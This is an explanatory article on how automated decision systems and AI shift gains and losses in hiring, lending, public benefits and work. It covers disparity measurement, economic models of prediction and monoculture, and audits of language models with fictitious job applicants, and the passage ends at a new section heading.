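# Automated inequality: who gains and who loses when AI enters hiring, credit, public services and work

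## What automated inequality means and how it can be measured

Automated inequality is the uneven spread of gains and losses that follows when organisations hand decisions about people to software. An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends such decisions, using fixed rules or a model learned from data. Employers use these systems to sort job applicants, lenders use them to price or refuse loans, and governments use them to decide who gets state support. Employers also use AI to do or reorganise work, which can change what people earn even when no system has judged them individually. Researchers disagree about how much these uses of AI and software widen existing gaps, and some evidence shows gaps narrowing.

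Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job and applies for another. The employer's software ranks 400 résumés and a recruiter reads the top 30. If she ranks 31st, the wages go to someone else, and the employer saves the hours it would have spent reading the rest. She also applies for a car loan. A scoring model estimates the chance that she will fail to repay, and the lender uses the estimate to refuse her or to charge a higher rate, which means she pays the lender more every month. Then she claims state support. Software checks her documents against the eligibility rules, finds one missing and closes the claim. The state keeps the payment, and she spends days on the phone trying to get it. Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the time, paperwork and stress involved in getting or keeping a public benefit.

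The outcome of any one of the three encounters can affect the others. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2016) describes a loop in which employers read a low credit score as a sign of an unreliable worker, so people with low scores find fewer jobs, become poorer, and see their scores fall again. Refusals at the hiring stage may do the most lasting damage. In *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, a review of 212 publications, Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) point out that an employer cannot assess or promote someone it never hired, so the effects of an early refusal can compound over a whole career.

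### The two books behind the debate

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil, a former mathematics professor and hedge-fund analyst, argues that mathematical models carry the choices and prejudices of the people who build them while looking neutral, and that organisations apply them cheaply and in bulk, mostly to people with little money. The privileged, she writes, are "processed more by people, the masses by machines". In Loyola University Chicago's review of the book, Owen King lists the three features O'Neil uses to identify a harmful model: the people it affects cannot see how it works, it operates at great scale, and it damages their interests.

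Her leading example is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., who was one of 206 teachers the school district fired in 2011 for low evaluation scores. Half of her score came from a statistical estimate of her pupils' progress, which outweighed excellent reviews from her principal and from parents. Wysocki suspected that teachers at her pupils' previous school had corrected the pupils' answers on earlier tests, which would have made a normal year look like a decline. Investigators did find unusual numbers of erasures there. The district had no way to learn whether it had fired the right people. Wysocki was out of work for only a few days before a school in a rich Virginia suburb hired her. The lasting loss was to the pupils of the poor school she left, who had lost a good teacher.

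Two years later, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks made a related argument about public services in *Automating Inequality*. She describes a "digital poorhouse", named after the institutions that once confined people who could not support themselves. She argues that automated tools for managing poverty continue the same punitive practices by deterring poor people from claiming public help and by monitoring and investigating those who do. Her cases, as listed on Macmillan's page for the book, are Indiana's computerised benefit claims, where any mistake counted as a failure to cooperate, a ranking of homeless people in Los Angeles for scarce housing, and a model in Pittsburgh that predicts which children might suffer abuse or neglect.

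Cases like these are good evidence of how a harm comes about, but they don't reliably show how common it is or whether the principals and caseworkers did any better before the software was introduced.

### Rules, learned predictions and language models

These cases involve several kinds of software, which fail in different ways. In fixed-rule automation, a person writes the conditions, such as closing a claim if a document is still missing after ten days. Anyone who obtains the rule can work out whom it will harm. The program applies the rule identically to everyone, so caseworkers can no longer show favouritism or overlook a trivial mistake.

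A learned prediction model is fitted to past records instead of being written as a set of conditions. Its builders start with, say, 50,000 past loans, each marked as good or bad, and a fitting procedure finds the combination of income, past arrears and other facts that best separates the two groups. The model then estimates the probability that a new applicant's loan will go bad, perhaps 0.12, and the lender chooses the cut-off. Errors can enter through the records or through the choice of what to predict. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives an example from hiring: if an employer whose staff are all much alike builds a model to find people who resemble its current top performers, the model will mark down applicants with unusual backgrounds. This can happen without a field for race or disability, because postcodes, gaps in employment and turns of phrase correlate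 with both. The example explains a mechanism, but researchers have to measure how large the effect is at any real employer.

Language models are learned models too, but their builders train them on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then tune them to follow instructions. A recruiter can paste in a résumé and a job advertisement and ask for a score out of ten. Usually nobody has fitted the model to that employer's records of which hires did well, and the score may change with the wording of the request. However, these models are unusually easy to test, because a researcher can submit the same résumé thousands of times and change only the name at the top.

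### Who gains, who loses, and at what point

The most familiar kind of inequality is between groups, where women and men, or Black and white applicants, get interviews, loans or payments at different rates.

Inequality within a group can grow while the gap between groups stays at zero. For example, an employer might interview 10 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men both before and after it buys a screening tool. Before the purchase, four of the ten women interviewed had taken years out of work to look after children; afterwards, none had. Comparing the interview rates of women and men would not show that four interviews had moved from women who had taken this time out to women who had not.

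There is also inequality between those who run a system and those it is used to judge. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Don’t trust that algorithm* (2016), O'Neil said that a model's owners define success, often as profit, and know far more about the people they score than those people know about them. O'Sullivan sees the same imbalance in the Dutch government's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, where the state gained from correct accusations and families bore all the harm from wrong ones. An agency could accuse every ethnic group at the same rate without changing this imbalance, which is one reason critics say fairness research often studies the wrong thing.

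A researcher must also choose which stage to measure. The first is the software's recommendation, such as the warehouse worker's place in the ranking. The second is what she actually receives, such as an interview, a job offer or an interest rate. The third is her income and savings some years later, which matter most to her economic wellbeing. Recommendations are the easiest to collect, often without any real applicant, but they can be a poor guide to the later outcomes. A recruiter may ignore the ranking. A borrower refused by one lender may get the same loan from another, or may find that every lender in town buys the same score. The measures can differ widely, as they did for Wysocki, who was dismissed after a terrible score but had a new job within days. Small differences can also build up, since a slight disadvantage repeated over dozens of applications may mean extra months without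 a wage.

### Compared with what?

These measurements show the effect of automation only when compared with what would have happened without it. Usually the comparison should be with the human process that the software replaced, and human processes have also produced unequal outcomes. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers, randomly giving each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* describes the same gap as one callback for about every 10 résumés sent by applicants with white names, and one for about every 15 sent by applicants with African-American names.

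Those figures imply callback rates of roughly 10 percent and 6.7 percent, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. If an employer replaced such recruiters with software that called back 10 percent of one group and 8 percent of the other, a test of the software alone would find a disparity and might well report it as a harm, even though the gap had shrunk from 3.3 points to 2. In *Cathy O’Neil’s Weapons of Math Destruction*, Collins argues against O'Neil that we should compare the alternatives and choose the better one, without treating the human as the default, while remembering that the better one may still not be very good.

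Comparing decisions before and after automation is difficult, partly because officials followed formulas long before computers took over. Eubanks (2018), in *The Digital Poorhouse*, concedes that forty years ago many decisions already rested on actuarial processes that "functioned more like computers than people", though the final decision was still left to human discretion. Software also changes how many decisions an organisation makes. If an agency used to investigate 1,000 claims a year and can now investigate 100,000, halving the error rate per claim still leaves it with fifty times as many wrongful accusations. Whether the system is an improvement then depends on whether errors are counted per claim or in total.

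### Disparity, discrimination and the four-fifths rule

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Calling a disparity discrimination is a judgement about why it exists and whether anything justifies it. European law, for instance, distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Victims of indirect discrimination do not need to prove intent.

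US employment practice has a numerical test for the size of a disparity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, set out the test in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). The guidelines treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it falls below four fifths of the highest group's rate, except when the difference rests on small numbers and could be chance. Adverse impact in the usual sense therefore requires both a ratio under 0.8 and a difference larger than chance would explain.

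To check whether a difference between men's and women's pass rates on a résumé screen could be due to chance, an auditor can divide the difference by its standard error, √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the overall pass rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. If the screen favoured neither group, a result above about 2 would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Applicants in each group | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio of rates | Difference in standard errors |
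|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 35 (35%) | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 (45%) | 0.90 | 7.1 |

With 20 applicants in each group, the ratio is below four fifths, but chance could easily explain it. With 100 in each group, the same ratio amounts to adverse impact. The employer with 10,000 applicants in each group passes the four-fifths test, even though 500 fewer women than men get through and chance cannot explain the gap. The guidelines allow action in cases like this, where a smaller difference is both statistically and practically significant.

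Under the guidelines, agencies ordinarily look at the whole hiring process before its parts, so they will usually take no action over a résumé screen that favors one group if later interviews restore the balance. If a procedure does have an adverse impact, the guidelines treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means showing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explains how to apply this assessment to AI selection tools.

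The arithmetic is based on the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. A worker who sues under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act must show that a particular procedure causes the disparity. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the employer must then prove the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

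The federal government is now dismantling much of this system. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said they had pressured employers into racial discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. By October the plan to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding the guidelines would leave Title VII in place, and private plaintiffs could still sue under it.

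The data are also at risk. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their staff numbers by race and sex each year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 in July to drop the requirement. Its chair argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, while opponents said the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. The EEOC's proposed rule (2026) would also end the companion reports. If it takes effect, researchers will find it harder to see whether a company's workforce changed after it automated its hiring. A separate item on the agency's agenda would end the requirement to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, without which employers could not calculate the ratios in the table above.

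### What each kind of study can establish

In a correspondence audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue such as the name, and compare the responses. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so they could conclude that the names caused the difference in callbacks. They could not observe who would have got the job or at what wage, since the applicants did not exist. They also could not determine the motive from callbacks alone. According to the NBER summary, employers may be prejudiced or may believe that race signals lower productivity. A researcher who runs the same test on software learns how the cue affects its recommendations, but still has to find out what recruiters do with them.

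Economists often call such audits field experiments, as Bertrand and Mullainathan do in their subtitle. The term is more useful for studies that randomly assign real people or cases to different treatments in their normal setting, for instance by sending half of a company's applicants to a software screen and half to recruiters. This gives the cleanest estimate of how the software affects the applicants it screens, and researchers can follow them afterwards to see what they earn. But each experiment covers one employer at one time, and usually leaves out people elsewhere who lost a job offer because a participant got it.

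Researchers often can't get permission to assign people at random, especially when public benefits are involved. They can instead use a natural experiment, which relies on a change they did not make. Suppose a state automates claims in some counties a year before the others. Over that year, the share of claims refused rises from 10 to 16 percent in the early counties and from 10 to 12 percent in the rest. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 4 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the refusal rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the software, so a good study checks whether the two rates moved together in earlier years.

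Courts, parliaments and auditors that investigate an automated system may be able to demand documents and question officials under oath. This lets them establish what the system did, who knew about it, whether it broke the law and how much money it took from whom. Statistical studies cannot establish most of this. But inquiries seldom estimate what would have happened under the old process, and governments open them because something has already gone badly wrong, so a collection of inquiries is weak evidence of how often automated systems fail.

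## What economic theory predicts about winners and losers

Suppose a bank installs a new scoring model and then rejects more Black applicants. The cause matters as much as the size of the increase, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Economists and computer scientists have identified several ways automation can move money and opportunities between people. The five that matter most for hiring, credit, public services and work are more accurate prediction, the choice of what to predict, shared vendors, scarcity, and the automation of tasks. The predicted effects of each depend on assumptions, and if those are wrong, the winners and losers can change places.

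### Sharper predictions

A lender that can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones charges them all the same rate, so the safe borrowers subsidize the risky ones. A more accurate model ends that subsidy. Which groups of borrowers gain depends on how risk is spread within each group, even if the groups are equally risky on average.

In an invented example, groups A and B have 100 borrowers each, and 10 percent of each group default. The lender's old model assigns all 200 borrowers a 10 percent risk of default. Its new model separates them by risk, and its estimates are exactly right. The lender adds one percentage point of interest for each percentage point of default risk.

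| Borrowers | Risk under old model | Risk under new model | Change in interest rate | If the lender refuses anyone above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in A | 10% | 5% | 5 points lower | Keep credit |
| 20 in A | 10% | 30% | 20 points higher | Lose credit |
| 50 in B | 10% | 4% | 6 points lower | Keep credit |
| 50 in B | 10% | 16% | 6 points higher | Lose credit |

If lenders set prices by risk, 80 people gain in group A and only 50 in group B. The average price stays the same in both groups, because the safer borrowers save as much in total as the riskier ones pay extra. The people who lose the most are also in group A.

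Lenders often refuse risky applicants instead of charging them more. If this lender refuses everyone with a default risk above 15 percent, 20 people lose credit in A and 50 in B. Of the 50 in B, 42 would have repaid.

Economists generally judge bias by a test that goes back to Gary Becker, under which a decision-maker is biased if the people it only just accepts perform differently from one group to another. Cowgill and Tucker (2019) apply this test to algorithms in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*. A lender that doesn't use applicants' group and holds everyone to the same accurate cut-off passes. Cowgill and Tucker accept that accurate, unbiased predictions can still have harmful side effects, but they attribute these to prediction itself and to wider social problems.

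Small changes to the example reverse the result. With a cut-off of 20 percent, the lender refuses nobody in B and still refuses 20 people in A. With a cut-off of 8 percent, the lender would have refused all 200 people under the old model, but under the new one it approves 80 in A and 50 in B. Nobody is worse off, but the two groups' approval rates, which were equal before, now differ by 30 percentage points.

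The effect of a model also depends on the decisions it replaces. If prejudiced loan officers had been treating everyone in B as a 14 percent risk, an accurate model would cut the average price in B by four points. The lender would also make money by finding good customers the officers had been overcharging or driving away. Cowgill and Tucker think this profit gives firms a reason to reduce bias even without regulation, but not to pursue other ideas of fairness.

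The example also assumes that competition forces the lender to pass savings on to borrowers. A lender without rivals could identify its safest borrowers and keep charging them the old rate. In the example, each person's risk is also fixed, but a rate 20 points higher could itself cause a default. Fuster and colleagues have looked for the effects of more accurate prediction in US mortgage records, using the actual spread of risk instead of an invented one.

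### Choosing what to predict

The lender's model predicted the outcome the lender cared about. Often nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers train a model to predict a proxy instead. If the proxy understates the real outcome more for one group than for another, the first group will get less than it should, even if the model predicts the proxy perfectly.

The standard example comes from American health care in the 2010s. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted each patient's costs for the coming year on the assumption that costly patients are the ones who need help. The researchers had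 records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the software's inputs and predictions, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital picked patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

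Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest that other barriers limited Black patients' care, such as transport, jobs and childcare, along with lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. Less care means lower bills, and the software counted lower bills as better health.

An ordinary test for adverse impact would not have detected this problem, because the software selected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold. Detecting the problem requires comparing selection with need.

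To show how much a better target would have helped, people usually quote a rise in the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The simulation relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which real software has to predict.

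The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, and these are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1 percent of the patients in the top-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic illness. However, the illness model was worse at finding high-cost patients. Those it picked accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those picked by the total-cost model.

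Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but their decisions did little to change the share of patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 percent among those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3 percent if patients had been picked at random from each band of scores.

This effect disappears when the stand-in measure is off by the same amount in every group, and it reverses when a high score brings something unwelcome. If an agency used a score with the same bias to choose whom to investigate for fraud, the group whose scores were too low would escape some investigations.

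Employers must also choose what a hiring model should predict. A model trained to copy recruiters' past decisions will copy their prejudices, but one trained on how well people did once hired may correct them. Cowgill and Tucker explain why this can work even with biased data. Suppose recruiters usually reject women for a warehouse job but sometimes let a few through on a busy day. Those women's work records act as a small accidental experiment, from which the model can learn what the recruiters overlooked. The correction fails if recruiters never let any women through, or if the supervisors who rate performance share their prejudice. In many office jobs, it's also unclear what the model should predict, since an employer that wants inventive staff would choose different people from one that wants efficient staff.

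### One vendor, many employers

The mechanisms so far each involve one lender, hospital or employer. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms (algorithmic monoculture), a person refused by one has less to gain from trying another.

Suppose ten employers each reject 40 percent of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about one in 9,500. If all ten use the same model and cut-off, the chance is 40 percent. If only five share the model and cut-off and the other five decide independently, it falls to about one in 240.

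Being rejected by every employer does a person more than ten times the harm of a single rejection, because they have nowhere else to apply. Comparisons between men and women can miss this harm, since the people rejected everywhere may have nothing in common except a trait that happened to count against them in the training data. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not help much, since rival models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

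However, the calculation counts people who pass a screen, not people who get jobs. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with a fixed number of openings, where the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. If ten employers have 5,000 jobs between them and 10,000 people apply, 5,000 people will go without. Separate evaluations give each applicant ten chances, so employers have to set a higher bar to avoid hiring too many people. If applicants are equally good and decisions are independent, each employer would accept about 7 percent of them, compared with 50 percent under a shared model.

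A shared hiring algorithm changes who misses out on jobs. Peng and Garg show that when many employers judge applicants separately, almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, because a strong applicant whom some employers underrate will impress at least one other. Under a shared algorithm, one unlucky score can shut a strong applicant out everywhere. But the people it scores highly get offers from every employer and can take the job they like best, so applicants on average end up in jobs they prefer.

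A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of applying widely. Peng and Garg note that US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through a common system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school, so this effect could help poorer applicants. Their model doesn't cover racial bias, and its result on the number of people hired fails if employers leave posts empty when the software finds too few people. Data such as the records of the hiring-test company pymetrics are needed to show how often one vendor's model shuts the same person out in practice.

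Employers can lose too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank candidates using its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires will be worse on average than if both had used their recruiters.

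When two firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, the firm that hires second can be worse off. It gets the second person on the shared list, even if the ranking is wrong, whereas a separate ranking would reassess everyone left. A shared algorithm that is only slightly more accurate than a recruiter doesn't make up for losing that independent assessment, but a much more accurate one does.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples suggest a modest loss in the quality of hires. With three candidates and a common assumption about ranking errors, the hires are about 4 percent worse. With three firms and four candidates, average quality is 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under another standard model of ranking errors, there is no loss. These figures measure the quality of the people hired, and so the employers' gain, but not how applicants fare.

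In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best achievable result to the worst stable result when everyone acts in their own interest. In their model it can't exceed two, so the hires are worth at least half of what the best mix of advice would deliver, however many firms there are.

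The proof compares the actual hires with those under the best mix. If at least half the value of the best hires lies in people whom rivals have already hired, that value isn't lost. Otherwise, more than half lies in people whom firms could still hire by changing their source of advice. If no firm wants to change, the firms' current hires must already be worth at least that much.

The guarantee holds only if the rankings put any two candidates in the right order more often than the wrong one, and if no employee costs more than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for employees who do, and in that case a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

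### Ranking people for scarce help

Employers compete for applicants, but a public agency is often the only source of help and has far too little for everyone who needs it. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that in this situation a more accurate ranking makes relative inequality worse, even if bias is removed from the model.

They assume two groups whose members differ in their true level of risk, Z. Risk follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group, but the average in group A is higher by an amount Δ. The agency doesn't see the true risk. It sees a score:

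Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

Here ε is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the score tracks true risk. The agency helps everyone whose score is above a threshold t, which rises as places become scarcer. When t is high, the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to exp(t × ρ × Δ), so scarcity and accuracy each amplify the other's effect on the ratio. When ρ = 0, the ranking is a lottery and both groups have the same chance, so noise reduces the disadvantage of the lower-scoring group.

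Moon and colleagues simulated two groups with a gap of half a standard deviation and a perfectly accurate score (ρ = 1). With enough places for 95 percent of people, the agency selects 97.4 percent of group A and 92.6 percent of group B, which are nearly equal rates. With places for 5 percent, it selects 7.4 percent of A and 2.6 percent of B, so a member of A is almost three times as likely to get help. If ρ were 0.5, the same formula would give about 6.3 and 3.7 percent, a ratio of 1.7.

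The conclusion depends on measuring inequality as a ratio. The gap is 4.8 percentage points in both simulated cases, and it is widest, at almost 20 points, when there are places for about half the population. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio because everyone's chances are small under rationing, so differences will look small however an agency allocates the places. That is a fair point, but focusing on the ratio can distract from the number of places. Replacing the accurate ranking with a lottery would raise group B's chances from 2.6 to 5 percent, while keeping the ranking and tripling the number of places would raise them to 9.3 percent.

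A wider ratio is not necessarily unjust. Moon and colleagues tested whether more accurate scores widen the ratio, using risk scores for 583 families known to a Toronto child welfare agency and for about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. They simulated less accurate models by adding noise to the scores, without changing any system in use. In both cases, more accurate scores widened the ratio, and the group that gained was the one at higher risk.

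If there were places for 5 percent of the cancer patients, the score would select 8.8 percent of Black patients and 4.5 percent of white patients. The records show that 10.7 percent of the Black patients and 5.5 percent of the white patients had died of the disease within five years. Both rates are about twice as high for Black patients, so if the scarce resource were faster treatment, the accurate ranking would allocate it roughly in proportion to deaths. If a high score led to an investigation instead, Black patients would bear that burden at about twice the rate of white patients. Moon and colleagues say their result holds in either case.

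One proposal is for an agency to put people with similar scores into a band and draw lots within it. This would narrow the ratio, but it would sometimes pass over a person in greater need. The mechanism that opens a gap between groups fades when there are enough places, and it requires the groups to differ in average risk. The borrowers in the lending example did not differ in average risk, but a gap still opened because risk was spread differently within each group.

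### Automating tasks

People can also lose when no system has scored them, because software has taken over part of their job. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo analyse this by treating production as a long list of tasks, each of which goes to workers or to machines. In a simple version of their model, customers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, so a group's pay depends on its share of the tasks and on total output:

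average pay = share of tasks × total output ÷ number of workers in the group

Automation reduces the share of output paid to a group of workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also has a productivity effect, raising output because firms adopt machines when they are cheaper than workers. The group's pay falls if its share shrinks proportionally more than output grows.

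In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, claims clerks earn 20, other workers earn 40 and the owners of machines receive 40. Software then takes over a quarter of the clerks' tasks, and output rises to 105. The clerks' share of output falls from 20 to 15 percent, so they earn 15.75, which is 21 percent less than before. Other workers earn 42, a rise of 5 percent, and the owners receive 47.25, a rise of 18 percent. With their smaller share, the clerks would break even only if output grew by a third.

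Mediocre software can be worse for workers than excellent software. A tool that is barely cheaper than the clerks it replaces takes over their tasks but adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such tools "so-so" technologies.

New tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose the clerks begin to handle appeals and check the software's decisions, and this work brings their share back to 20 percent. They then earn 21, more than they started with. This requires people to be better or cheaper than machines at the new tasks, which is far from certain when the software is general enough to learn those tasks too. The clerks also gain only if employers give the new work to them and not to newly hired engineers.

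The prediction changes under other assumptions. If clerks can move easily into other occupations, they lose less, but the added competition holds down pay for workers already there. If cheaper claims handling leads people to buy much more insurance, demand for the clerks' remaining tasks may grow enough to offset the tasks they lost. If the software only speeds up work that clerks keep, the simple model predicts higher pay. Payroll records can show which of these effects has been stronger so far.

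### What theory leaves open

These models give little indication of how large the effects are. The loss in hire quality from a shared hiring algorithm can be zero, a fraction of a percent or 4 percent, with a theoretical maximum of half, depending on how ranking errors behave. Nobody can tell from the mathematics which case a real labour market resembles.

Often even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The hospital software and the breast cancer scores both ranked Black and white American patients, but greater accuracy would have had different consequences in each case. If the hospital software had predicted costs better, it would have reproduced more closely the barriers that kept Black patients' bills low. Better predictions of deaths from the breast cancer scores would have directed more help to Black patients, who died more often. Knowing only how accurate the software was, or whether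 it used race, would not distinguish the two cases.

Several mechanisms can also operate at once. An employer might replace prejudiced recruiters with an accurate model, which helps the applicants those recruiters used to reject. But it might also buy the model from the vendor that all its competitors use, and then cut half its recruitment staff. The net effect on inequality depends on how many people each change affects and how much money is involved.

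People and firms also adapt to algorithms. Applicants learn to imitate any signal that is easy to fake, which makes it less useful. Cowgill and Tucker warn that an employer under pressure over its algorithm might fix it, or might return to human judgement, where bias is harder to detect. They argue that regulators should therefore judge systems by their outcomes instead of dictating how engineers build them. Someone would then have to measure those outcomes, including what happens to people the system turns away.

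## Tests of language models with fictitious job and loan applicants

Economists developed the correspondence audit to study human recruiters. It uses invented applicants who differ only in a cue such as the name. Researchers now use it on language models, and the results vary between generations of models and with how the researcher asks the question.

### The human baseline

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Stronger résumés received 30 percent more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded white, but not significantly more when it sounded African-American, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

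*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) gives a better benchmark from a much larger test. The researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90 percent of people with it were of one race. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

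The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gaps were similar whichever outside firm's software ran the hiring website, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

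### Fourteen models answer yes or no

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and gave it the company, job title, location, date and one candidate's profile. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the candidate a phone interview. Gao and colleagues set every model to choose its most probable answer and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that can do it before answering.

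They then calculated the callback gap:

gap = (share of white-named candidates who get a yes − share of Black-named candidates who get a yes) × 100

Most pairs don't affect the gap between the two groups' shares of yes decisions, because both candidates get the same answer. The gap depends only on the pairs where the decisions differ. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.12 percent of all pairs. McNemar's test shows that a split of 953 to 443 is further from even than chance would produce.

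| Model | Released | Candidates who get a yes | Yes for white name only | Yes for Black name only | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
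| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that models sometimes change their answer when nothing in the prompt has changed. A differing decision is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. GPT-oss-120b gave differing decisions in almost 12 percent of pairs, but these split nearly evenly.

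Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the testing of 14 models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected when training models to avoid bias, then got closer to neutral. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't test it. The study also includes only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it can't show how that generation of models behaved in general.

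They also write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeded the employers' gap, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues themselves report 2.1 points for the employers, which is about the same as the model's gap. But the model's gap is smaller relative to its rate of positive responses, because GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91 percent of candidates and the employers contacted only 24 percent. The employers' gap was 9 percent of the rate for Black names, and the model's was about 2.4 percent.

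None of the fourteen race gaps comes close to failing the four-fifths test. The widest was in Llama-3.1-8B, which approved about 40.5 percent of white-named candidates and 43.5 percent of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.93. One gender gap seems to fail the test, that of Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), which approved roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, a ratio of about 0.79.

### Other questions, other patterns

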